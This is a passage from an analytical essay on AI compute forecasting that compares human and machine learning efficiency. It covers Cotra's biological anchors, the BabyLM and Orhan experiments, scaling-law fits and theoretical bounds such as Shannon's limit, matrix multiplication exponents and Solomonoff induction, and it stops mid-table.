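Counting one lifetime treats a newborn as a blank slate. Cotra notes that babies may come with an intuitive grasp of faces, physical objects and the structure of language, all of which a model has to learn from its data. She therefore also estimated how much computation every animal brain had performed since the first neurons. Evolution has had about 1e16 seconds. Cotra assumed that around 1e21 animals were alive at any moment and that the average one was no cleverer than a nematode, a tiny worm, at about 1e4 FLOP/s:

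1e16 s × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

If all of this counts as training, the comparison reverses, and a run of 1e29 FLOP would use twelve orders of magnitude less computation than nature did.

The figure is very rough. It includes every branch of the animal kingdom, though some may not have been necessary for human intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander gives Australia's marsupials as an example in *Biological Anchors*, his Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's report. The figure also leaves out the animals' environment, which rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating as well.

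Babies inherit the results of evolution only through the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, much of it unrelated to the brain. A trillion-parameter model has over a thousand times as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The genome is therefore too small to hold a large library of facts, but it could still encode an excellent method of learning, since a method can be short.

AI developers also start with model designs and training programs that came out of decades of research, and nobody counts the computation spent on that research as part of a training run. Leaving evolution out is consistent with this. The lifetime figure is also more useful for estimating how far software can improve, because researchers who found a starting point as good as a newborn's brain would not have to repeat evolution's computation. But the figure doesn't measure how hard such a starting point is to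 find.

### Comparing nature with engineering

Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation a transformative model would need with 2020 methods. She could not assume that those methods were as good as the brain's, and no one could measure the difference directly. She therefore looked at how engineers had done against evolution in other areas, using Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The artificial versions tended to be 1 to 3 orders of magnitude less energy-efficient and 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more expensive to make.

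To apply this to AI, Cotra compared running a brain to the energy that a natural object uses from day to day, and a lifetime of learning to the energy that it takes to make the object. She adjusted the two separately:

| Quantity | Brain | Cotra's adjustment | Model with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 1e15 FLOP/s | about 10-fold | 1e16 FLOP/s |
| Lifetime of learning | 1e24 FLOP | about 1,000-fold | 1e27 FLOP |

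She had further reasons for making the second adjustment larger. A model that takes ten times as much computation to run generally has more parameters and needs more data, so it takes about a hundred times as much computation to train. Existing models had also trained on far more experience than a person gets. By her count, the language model GPT-3 had read as much as a person could in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies' inborn advantages were another reason. She still described the factor of 1,000 as somewhat arbitrary, and gave it a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude.

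Other accounts of her report give different sizes for the adjustment, mostly because they refer to different steps. Astral Codex Ten's review gives one order of magnitude, which is the adjustment for running a model. Epoch AI gives a lifetime estimate of 1e27 FLOP, which already includes the factor of 1,000, and then a median of 1e28. The last factor of ten probably comes from a later step, in which Cotra reduced the probability of low figures. She reasoned that if about 1e24 FLOP were enough, somebody would probably have built a transformative model already, since AlphaStar had used about 1e23 and wealthy companies could have paid for much larger runs. The lifetime estimate is now the usual benchmark for human learning, but she gave it only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

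In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, raised an objection that Alexander said was new to him and reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Schneider-Joseph gives Cotra's adjustment as about 2.5 orders of magnitude, plus or minus one. That figure matches neither adjustment in her calculation, though it may describe the comparisons she drew on. He lists some of them: dialysis machines are less efficient than kidneys, solar panels are more efficient than leaves, and the V100 chip performs a certain number of FLOP per watt. He points out that most of these have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and that someone using them to judge the algorithms of 2000 or 2040 would reach almost the same answer.

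This matters because Cotra's forecast starts from the requirement in 2020 and halves it every two to three years as algorithms improve. A forecaster who used the same comparisons in 2000, with the same adjustment and rate of progress, would have expected the requirement to fall between 100-fold and 1,000-fold by 2020. Cotra's forecast would start in 2020 from the same requirement that the earlier one started from in 2000. The two forecasts can't both be right, and the comparisons with kidneys and leaves give no reason to prefer one starting date over the other.

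The objection is strong against the tenfold adjustment for running a model, although the AI of the time gave that adjustment some support. Cotra also compared programs with animals of similar computing power, and judged AlphaStar about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander did not know how to interpret that comparison, since bees don't play StarCraft. The objection is weaker against the thousandfold adjustment for learning. That adjustment drew partly on Christiano's comparison of manufacturing costs, which has the same weakness, but also on the amount of experience that GPT-3 and AlphaStar had needed. This evidence would have been different in 2000 and will change again as methods improve.

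## Human learning as a benchmark for data

Cotra based part of her thousandfold adjustment for learning on how much GPT-3 had read. Data efficiency means how few examples or words a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and people seem to be thousands of times more data-efficient than language models. This comparison seems more reliable than the comparison in FLOP because researchers can count words but have to guess how much computation a brain performs.

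### Words heard and words read

Children hear an estimated 2 million to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate to calculate a total of 24 million to 84 million words by age 12, which it rounds up to 100 million. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, which comes to about 200 million by adulthood.

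BERT, a Google model from 2018, was trained on a little over 3 billion words, about 30 times a child's total. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, on about 2 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three-quarters of an English word, so Llama 2's training text was about 15,000 times a child's total. Patel estimates that the leading models of 2026 are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 10 trillion tokens the ratio is 75,000, and at 100 trillion it is 750,000. As with the gap in FLOP, the growth reflects larger training runs, not worse methods. Some of the extra text must also contribute to the model's wider knowledge, but the ratio doesn't show how much.

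A child also sees and touches the things that words refer to. An optic nerve has about a million fibres, and a common estimate is that each fibre carries around 10 bits a second, or 1e7 bits a second in total. The second eye adds little because it sees nearly the same scene. A child is awake for about 2e8 seconds before age 12, so the eyes send the brain about 2e15 bits. Well-compressed text takes up about 4 bits per token, so 40 trillion tokens hold 1.6e14 bits. By this count, the child has received over ten times as much data as the model.

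Patel estimates that a person senses only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens before adulthood, which would mean the model was trained on far more data. The two counts differ so much because most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it to count. Patel and Steven Byrnes point out that people blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. Sight therefore can't be essential, though blind children still learn from touch and movement.

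Inborn structure probably helps too, though the genome is too small to hold a large number of facts. People also go over what they have heard, which gives the brain more chances to learn from the same words. A count of words heard includes neither the inborn structure nor this repetition.

### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what models can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a suitable dataset. In the first year, 56% of it was speech, mostly film subtitles and transcribed conversation, and about 40% was intended or suitable for children.

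One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Another test, GLUE, covers tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The winners of the first round improved the model's design and scored higher overall than Llama 2, which was trained on more than 10,000 times as much text. Many other teams tried to imitate childhood by presenting simple text before difficult text, but Warstadt and colleagues found that this mostly failed.

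Entrants could at first train their models on the same text as often as they liked, and in 2024 the models that made more passes tended to do better. The organisers therefore limited training to ten passes in the third round (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). As a baseline, they retrained the 2024 winner under the new rule. No new model trained on 100 million words beat it, and the best averaged 39.0, against 43.5 for the baseline. In the 10-million-word track, two models averaged 42.3, against 37.4 for the best baseline. But the average includes measures of how closely a model's behaviour resembles a person's, and on the language tasks alone the best score rose only from 57.3 to 58.3.

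Some of the 2025 models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but on GLUE they did worse than both Llama and people. The organisers had also hoped to test the models by putting a few examples of a task in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn that way. They cite evidence that this ability appears only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, at least 19 times a child's total. The number of words a child gets therefore seems to be enough for learning most grammar, but not everything else a child learns along with it.

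Training on images as well as text has not closed the gap so far. The organisers added text paired with images in 2024 (*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, 2024), but no entry that used it beat the baselines in 2024 or 2025. Charpentier and colleagues suspect this is partly because of how they supplied the images. The fourth round, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), extends the challenge to languages other than English.

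BabyLM matches models to children in the number of words but not in the amount of computation. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token processed. The 2025 baseline had 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, so training took about 1.2e18 FLOP. At Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs that much computation in twenty minutes. A child learns over twelve years, although much of the brain's work in that time has nothing to do with language.

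### Using computation to save data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, tested how much more a model can learn from a small body of text when computation is unlimited. The researchers took 200 million tokens of web text and first tried the standard approach of using a larger model and training on the text repeatedly. Beyond a certain point, both changes made the model worse because it memorised the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

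They then increased weight decay to about 30 times its usual strength. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, can do better than one large model because each member picks up different patterns.

Kim and colleagues measured the gain by asking how much text the standard approach would need to reach the same loss, or prediction error. They estimated the loss with unlimited computation by fitting curves to their results.

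| Method | Loss on 200 million tokens | Gain in data efficiency | Gain without extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | none | none |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Unlimited number of such models | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

The last column gives the gains from the models they actually trained, a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and an ensemble of five. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggested that the gains would persist as the amount of text grew. In a separate test, they gave an existing Llama model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble given 4 billion tokens of this training beat a single model given 73 billion with the usual settings. Since the Llama model had already been trained on trillions of tokens, this result shows how little data a trained model can need to add a skill, but it is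 weak evidence about learning from scratch.

The extra computation was large. Kim and colleagues found that the members of an ensemble should make twice as many passes over the text as a single model, which at this size means 16. The cost of the ensemble is then

5 models × 6 FLOP × 1.4e9 parameters × 2e8 tokens × 16 passes = 1.3e20 FLOP.

A developer with plenty of fresh text would normally use about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 1.3e20 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 1 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, about 100 times as much text as the ensemble used. That model would almost certainly be better than the ensemble, so the ensemble has higher data efficiency but lower training efficiency. Distilling an ensemble of eight into one small model kept 83% of the benefit, but distillation reduces the compute needed to run the model, not to train it.

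A widely used scaling law shows how steep this trade can become. Researchers at DeepMind published it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and A, B and E are constants. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and its data. When a developer divides computation between size and data in the best way, the term with N makes up 45% of the rest of the loss and the term with D makes up 55%. A larger model with less data can reach the same loss, at the following cost:

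| Share of the original text | Model size | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| A quarter | 12 times | 3.1 times |
| An eighth | 12,000 times | 1,500 times |

An infinitely large model would remove only the 45% that comes from limited model size. The data term could then grow from 55% to 100% without raising the total, so the model would need 8.5 times less text. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size can't explain why people need thousands to millions of times less data than models, so people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

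The factor of 8.5 is a limit only for models that follow this formula, which describes one particular way of training. In the Stanford experiments, the loss of a single model levelled off at 3.43 as its size increased, but an ensemble of three small models reached a lower loss. Better methods can therefore get past the limit on what increasing size alone can achieve, although the gains so far are tiny compared with the gap between models and children.

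Some changes save both data and computation. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained a model to predict artificial patterns that contained no language and evolved by hidden rules. The model then learned from ordinary text about 1.5 times faster. Developers have had little reason to look for savings in data alone while fresh text was plentiful. That may change, because web text is growing by only 3% a year while the computation used for training on such text grows fourfold, according to figures cited by Kim and colleagues.

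### How Orhan's estimate fell from a million years to two

Emin Orhan of New York University tried to measure the gap in vision by training models on roughly what people see. The first study, *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan 2021, presented at a workshop in 2022), used 1,301 hours (54 days) of video. About half came from cameras on the heads of adults and young children, and the rest from films.

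The models learned from the video without labels, using one of two methods. In temporal classification, a model predicts which five-minute stretch of video a frame belongs to. In DINO, two copies of a network receive different versions of the same image and are trained to produce similar outputs. Orhan then gave each model 13 labelled photographs for each of ImageNet's thousand categories, about 1% of the labelled set, to match the number people had received in an earlier experiment. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the model's top five predictions. The two people tested had scored about 95% and 88%, so Orhan took 90% as human level.

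Models trained on all the video scored about 43%. Orhan also trained models on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of it, fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of viewing time, and extended the line to 90%.

| Labelled photographs | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as for the people | 900,000 years | 1.4 billion years |
| 2% | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
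| All, adjusting only one final layer | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

Orhan considered the bottom row irrelevant to the comparison with people, who had seen only a few labelled examples. But they had probably met many of the categories before the experiment, so Orhan also tried 2%. That small change cut the estimates by two to three orders of magnitude.

DINO's estimate was over a thousand times longer than the other method's, even though DINO performed slightly better when trained on all the video. It also performed much better with very little video, so its line rose less steeply and took longer to reach 90%. This made the method that learned more from scarce data look less data-efficient. The forecast of 1.4 billion years extrapolates a trend seen over a 1,000-fold range of data to nearly ten billion times as much data as Orhan had.

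Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, changed the model's size and the sharpness of the images as well as the amount of video. The video now came to 4,971 hours, and the models learned by filling in the hidden 80% of each image. Orhan trained 78 models, with 22 million to 633 million parameters, and fitted a formula in which three terms multiply one another:

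accuracy = (a + b log n) × (c + d log p) × (e + f log r)

Here n is the amount of video, p is the number of parameters, r is the number of pixels, and the other letters are fitted constants. Because the terms multiply, a larger model with sharper images gains more accuracy from each extra hour of video.

The best model had seen about 0.6 years of video and scored 59.8% with 1% of the labels and 71.4% with 2%. The formula predicted that if Orhan quadrupled all three quantities, giving a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 2.3 years of video, the scores would rise to 83.5% and 93.6%. Models could therefore reach human level on the 2% test with less visual experience than a small child has, although the same model would still fall short of 90% on the strict 1% test, which had produced the estimates of a million and a billion years.

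When Orhan kept the smallest model and the original image size and increased only the amount of video, the result was again 1 million to 100 million years. The first estimate was reasonable for a small model with blurry images, but it couldn't show how much data the learning method needed, because the model's size and image resolution limited its performance. The second estimate also requires much less extrapolation, fourfold in each quantity instead of ten-billionfold in one. Training at that scale would take about 64 times as much computation as Orhan's largest run, since four times as many parameters would process four times as many frames with four times as many pixels.

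The second estimate is still an extrapolation, and object recognition is one narrow skill. On a harder test with distorted images, people average 72.3%. Orhan's formula predicted 70.6% for a model with 15.8 billion parameters trained on 14 years of video, even with the extra labels.

### Would a fair comparison close the gap?

In 2026 some participants in online debates about AI argued that most of the gap would disappear in a fair comparison. Their standard example is driving, which a teenager learns in 20 or 30 hours, while car companies train their systems on billions of miles. The teenager, however, has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters by redrawing a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise its ladders, enemies and other objects. Players took under two minutes to finish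 the original and more than twenty to finish the redrawn version.

Patel replies that even 16 years of experience is 1,000 to 10,000 times less than the car companies have used. Byrnes accepts that counting only the driving lessons is unfair, but he thinks a large gap remains. He argues that if existing methods learned as people do, a company could train a general learning program on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then give it 30 hours of driving. That would be far easier than what the car companies have done, so he thinks somebody would have done it already.

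The other side answers that such a model might be too big to fit in a car. The computer in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, whereas the brain has over 100 trillion synapses. Orhan's second study supports the idea that small models waste data. But the car's memory limits only the finished model that drives it, and a company could still train a much larger model in a data centre to show that the method works. Byrnes also doubts that the brain is just a very large language model, because the brain keeps learning throughout life and its circuits look quite different.

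Patel's best evidence concerns models that have already had general training. Developers who want to add a skill to such a model hire hundreds of experts to write examples, and the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. A programmer learning another language needs far less instruction. Evolution and childhood can't explain this difference, because the model has already been trained on trillions of words. However, a model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example in its prompt. This learning is fast, but it usually lasts only as long as the conversation.

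The two sides also count practice differently. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each and beat the human score on 15 of them. Those who think the gap is small take this result as proof that machines can learn from little experience. But between moves the program also practiced with its own model of the game, and Byrnes would count that practice too. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which played 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns.

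For estimates of training efficiency, Byrnes's way of counting is better, since an imagined game takes computation just as a real one does. But the data gap doesn't necessarily show how much computation a better method would save. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics chip could eventually train a human-level AI, but he says he bases this mainly on his estimate of the brain's computation and only secondarily on its data efficiency. His opponents expect most ways of saving data to involve more rehearsal, larger models or artificial text, and think training will take at least a thousand times more computation than a gaming chip can supply. If they are right, training on as few words as a child learns from could take more computation than training does now.

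## Mathematical bounds on learning

Only a proof could establish a limit that no learner can exceed, because comparisons with people show only what some learners have achieved. Such a proof exists for error-correcting codes, and the best designs come within about 0.1% of the limit in theory. Nobody has an equivalent proof for learning, but forecasters have tried to base estimates on the closest theorems.

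### A limit that engineers almost reached

An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair the damage done by noise. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved a limit on how fast a noisy channel can carry information. If the channel has a bandwidth of W hertz and the signal is S times as powerful as the noise, then

bits per second < W × log2(1 + S)

Sending two bits per second for every hertz therefore takes a signal more than three times as powerful as the noise, whatever the code.

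Shannon also proved that some codes come arbitrarily close to this limit. He showed that a long code chosen at random almost certainly works. Nobody could use such a code, because the receiver would have to compare the signal with every possible message, and there are about 1e30 possible 100-bit messages. But the proof meant that any gap between a working code and the limit was room for improvement.

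Engineers measure the gap in decibels of signal power, where 10 decibels is a factor of ten. The figures below come from *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006), a history of the field.

| Method | Gap in decibels | Power above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 | 500% |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 | 17% |
| Low-density parity-check code, 2001, simulated | 0.040 | 0.9% |
| Low-density parity-check code, 2001, in theory | 0.0045 | 0.1% |

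A turbo code encodes the message twice, the second time with its bits shuffled. The receiver has a decoder for each version, and the two decoders repeatedly exchange their estimates of each bit. A low-density parity-check code arranges the bits in many small, overlapping groups, each of which must contain an even number of ones. The receiver uses these rules to correct its estimates step by step.

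Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes in the early 1960s, but they were too complex for the computers of the time, and researchers largely forgot them for over 30 years. In *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*, Chung, Forney and colleagues (2001) came within 0.0045 decibels of Shannon's limit, in theory, with only one change to Gallager's idea, which was to put some bits in far more parity checks than others.

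Engineers could measure the gap between their codes and Shannon's limit for two reasons. Shannon's lower bound on signal power is the true minimum, since he also proved that codes can approach it. The task of delivering bits at a given rate over a given channel, with at most a given share of errors, also stayed the same, so engineers in 1960 and 2001 could measure their codes against the same number.

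Shannon's limit applies only to signal power. The code simulated in 2001 used blocks of 10 million bits, and the 0.0045-decibel figure assumes infinitely long blocks and a very large number of decoding steps. Engineers got close to the limit partly by using more computation, and Shannon's theorem doesn't specify how much they need.

### The error that no model can remove

The closest counterpart for language models is the irreducible loss. It is the constant E in the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

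loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in five has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6. Some loss remains however large the model size N and the number of training tokens D, because text isn't fully predictable. A sentence that begins "She was born in" can continue in many ways, and even someone who knew the exact probability of each would often guess wrong.

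Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated E, the irreducible loss, at 1.69, which is the uncertainty of a choice between 5.4 equally likely tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI checked this estimate in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They estimated E at 1.82 (standard error 0.03), or 6.2 equally likely tokens. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it found the best values.

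A difference of 0.12 in E greatly changes the formula's predictions of how much computation a low loss requires. The table applies both versions, assuming the best split between model size and data and the usual six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Target loss | Computation by the 2022 fit | Computation by the 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 8e22 FLOP | 2.5e23 FLOP |
| 1.90 | 1e24 FLOP | 2e25 FLOP |
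| 1.85 | 6e24 FLOP | 4e27 FLOP |
| 1.80 | 7e25 FLOP | impossible |

At a loss of 2.00, the two versions differ by a factor of three, and at 1.85 they differ by a factor of more than 600. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, was 0.23 above the floor under the first version and 0.16 above it under the second.

More careful fitting may not settle the value of E, because every model in the data has a loss some distance above the floor. *Skaling* (2026) describes E as "only weakly identified" because the other constants can shift to compensate for a slightly different floor, leaving the curve still close to the data. This appears to cause much of the formula's error in extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the formula fits well within the range of the data but predicts worse the further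 it goes beyond it.

Knowing E exactly would establish only how low the loss can go. The amounts of computation in the table depend just as much on the other four constants, which describe one way of training one kind of model. A better method could reach the same loss with far less computation without changing E.

Hoffmann and colleagues mention a theoretical limit on one of those constants. With the kind of step-by-step training they used, the data term can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than 1/√D, an exponent of 0.5. Their fitted exponent was 0.28, and they urged researchers to raise it. They also cite a result for simple two-layer networks that gives 0.5 for the size term. If both exponents were 0.5, halving the avoidable part of the loss would take 16 times as much computation, compared with 88 times by the original fit and 49 times by the refit. However, the limit covers only one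 family of training methods. It also applies to the number of training examples rather than to computation, and a method could use few examples but perform a huge amount of computation on each.

### The ImageNet calculation

*GATE* tries to derive a minimum amount of training computation from a theorem. Bubeck and Sellke proved the theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), a paper on why neural networks need so many parameters. In general, a model with n parameters can fit n data points, just as n unknowns are enough to solve n equations. Bubeck and Sellke showed that a smooth fit, in which a small change to the input causes only a small change to the output, takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions of the data.

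The argument assumes that the labels contain some random noise. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data, so the chance that any particular smooth function matches n noisy labels is only about e^(−nd). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so p must be about as large as nd for a smooth one to fit. A smaller model can still fit the data, but only with a function that is steeper by a factor of about √(nd/p).

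*GATE* applies the result to ImageNet and sets n at 1,000 and d at 40, an estimate of how many independent ways the photographs vary. It divides each photograph into about 4,000 small patches and guesses that better methods could reduce these to 400. The calculation is then:

N = 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 parameters

D = 1,000 × 400 = 400,000 patches

C = 6 × N × D ≈ 1e11 FLOP

Set against the 4e21 FLOP of the leading image model, this gives *GATE*'s gap of ten orders of magnitude, or 10.6 before rounding.

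In the theorem, n is the number of training examples, but 1,000 is the number of categories. The usual ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs. Since n affects both the number of parameters and the amount of data, correcting it raises the minimum by a factor of 1,280 squared, or about 1.6 million. Bubeck and Sellke made their own rough estimate for the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, with a much higher value of d. The last row below uses their parameter count in *GATE*'s formula.

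| Assumption | Parameters | Minimum computation | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 categories, d = 40 | 4e4 | 1e11 FLOP | 10.6 |
| 1.28 million images, d = 40 | 5e7 | 1.6e17 FLOP | 4.4 |
| 14 million images, Bubeck and Sellke's estimate | 1e10 to 1e11 | 3e20 to 3e21 FLOP | 0.1 to 1.1 |

Correcting only n reduces the gap to 4.4 orders of magnitude, less than the five that *GATE* adopts as its default ceiling for software. Using the higher value of d removes most of the remaining gap. Bubeck and Sellke call their application of the theorem to real data "highly speculative", mainly because nobody knows the right d. For handwritten digits, the theorem predicted that smooth models would need 1 million to 10 million parameters, while experiments suggested between 200,000 and 3 million. The prediction was roughly right, and much better than the 60,000 that comes from counting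 examples alone.

None of the figures in the table is a true lower bound on computation. Without the guess that patches can shrink tenfold, the minimum in the last row would be up to 3e22 FLOP, about eight times what the image model used, and a true minimum can't exceed the computation used in a completed training run.

One reason for this contradiction is that an image model can pass the test without being smooth. It can classify ordinary photographs well even if tiny changes to their pixels would make it misclassify them. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that nobody had yet built an ImageNet model that resists such changes because the networks trained for that purpose, with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, were too small.

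The theorem also limits only the number of parameters, and converting that to computation relies on the rule C = 6ND. That rule gives the computation used in the usual way of training, in which a model adjusts all its parameters for every piece of data. Other ways of setting parameters can take much less. To show that their bound is nearly tight, Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that stores every training example and its label, and gives the right answer near each of them. It needs about n × d parameters and no training beyond copying the data. It would be useless on new photographs, because its output is zero everywhere else. The method that fits the training data with the least computation can therefore be one that learns nothing, so a bound on the computation needed for fitting doesn't establish how much learning needs.

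*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) broadens the theorem to cover models with several outputs and examples that depend on one another, among other cases, but the theorem still relates the number of parameters to smoothness. Forecasters therefore can't use the ImageNet calculation to set either a minimum or a maximum on the room for improvement.

### Why lower bounds on computation are rare

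A proof of a lower bound has to rule out every more efficient method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas an existence proof needs only one working method. The bound on sorting is tight partly because it covers only methods that compare items two at a time.

Matrix multiplication shows how hard the general problem is. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices takes up most of the computation in training a language model. The method taught in schools needs n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster one. If each matrix is split into four blocks, the school method multiplies pairs of blocks eight times, but Strassen's method adds and subtracts blocks so that seven multiplications are enough. The blocks can be multiplied the same way, using smaller and smaller blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, this reduces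 the number of multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 steps. Mathematicians have been trying to lower this exponent since the method was published. *Partial and weighted matrix multiplication* (2024) and later papers record their progress. The last column gives the number of steps for tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors.

| Result | Exponent | Steps for 10,000 rows |
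|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1e12 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 1.7e11 |
| Pan, 1978 | 2.79 | 1.4e11 |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.3755 | 3.2e9 |
| Google DeepMind and others, 2026 | 2.371177 | 3.1e9 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 1e9 |
| Proved lower bound | 2 | 1e8 |

The lower bound is trivial because the answer contains n² numbers, and writing them down takes n² steps. After more than half a century of work, nobody has proved that the exponent must be higher than 2.

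The best known exponent for matrix multiplication hardly changed from 1990 until 2026. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered it by 0.00016 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). They tuned 7 million numbers in an existing type of proof, where earlier researchers had tuned about 25,000. About 40% of the gain came from improving the tuning procedure with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that rewrites programs. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) then lowered the exponent by another 0.00002.

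All of these improvements used the laser method, which Strassen introduced in the 1980s. Mathematicians had proved that the method, applied to its usual starting point, could never bring the exponent below 2.3078. According to *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024), about a decade of papers had concentrated on getting closer to that number. The limit applied only to this method, and three preprints from OpenAI then reached 2.25 with a different approach.

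The laser method, as Li (2026) explains in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, starts from a calculation known to take few operations and breaks it into many small matrix multiplications. These can't be combined directly into one large multiplication because the same index counts rows in one piece and columns in another, so mathematicians had to discard some pieces to keep the rest separate. The OpenAI preprints contain a way to combine them, with extra computation that becomes negligible for very large matrices. When Li applied this one step to Strassen's example from the 1980s, the exponent fell from 2.479 to 2.322, lower than anything the laser method had produced in the decades since.

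For matrices with 10,000 rows, the gap between the best exponent and the lower bound amounted to a factor of 30 before the OpenAI result and a factor of 10 after it. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap can be closed, even though the task is simple and exactly defined. The practical room for improvement may be smaller than the exponents suggest, because they describe matrices that grow without limit and leave out constant factors. In the methods developed after Strassen's, these factors are so large that ordinary programs don't use those methods.

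Training an AI system is much harder to analyse than matrix multiplication. Even a perfect bound on matrix multiplication wouldn't limit the compute needed for training, since a developer could switch to a model that multiplies fewer matrices. *GATE* notes that many standard algorithms already match a proved lower bound on how running time grows with problem size, and it infers that progress in AI software must also have a ceiling. That inference seems right, but those algorithms solve exactly defined problems. Nobody has defined "as capable as a person" precisely enough to prove anything about the minimum compute it requires.

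### The ideal predictor

One theory covers learning in general. In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of k bits a weight of 2^(−k), so shorter programs count for more, and combines the programs' forecasts using these weights.

Solomonoff induction learns from very little data. Suppose that a program of K bits describes the process that generates the data. A predictor that knew this process from the start would still make some errors, which correspond to the irreducible loss. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't know the process, but its total extra loss over all the data it will ever see is at most about K bits. If a program of a billion bits described how people write, the extra loss over a trillion tokens would average at most about 0.001 bits per token. After 1.4 trillion tokens,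 Chinchilla was 0.2 to 0.3 bits per token above the irreducible loss, according to the two fits of its scaling law.

Nobody knows how long such a program would be, and its length also depends on the programming language. More importantly, no computer can run the predictor. It would have to determine which programs will eventually produce the right data and which will run forever without doing so, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether a program ever stops. A version that tries only short programs, each for a limited time, could run in principle, but there are about 1e301 programs of 1,000 bits, and a useful description of human language would surely be longer than that.

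Solomonoff induction sets a standard for data efficiency that no real system can meet. It cannot serve as a standard for training efficiency because it would require infinitely many FLOP, unlike the models that forecasters would want to compare with it.

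## Estimates of the room beyond human learning

No theorem shows how efficiently a machine could learn, so anyone estimating the room beyond human learning has to think of possible improvements and guess how much each would add. In their August 2025 paper for Forethought, which simulates what happens once AI systems take over AI research, Davidson and Houlden listed seven ways to learn more efficiently than a human brain and gave a range for the gain from each. In the table, a threefold gain is half an order of magnitude.

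| Possible improvement | Gain | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | scaling law for language models |
| Only relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | hours of study in a day |
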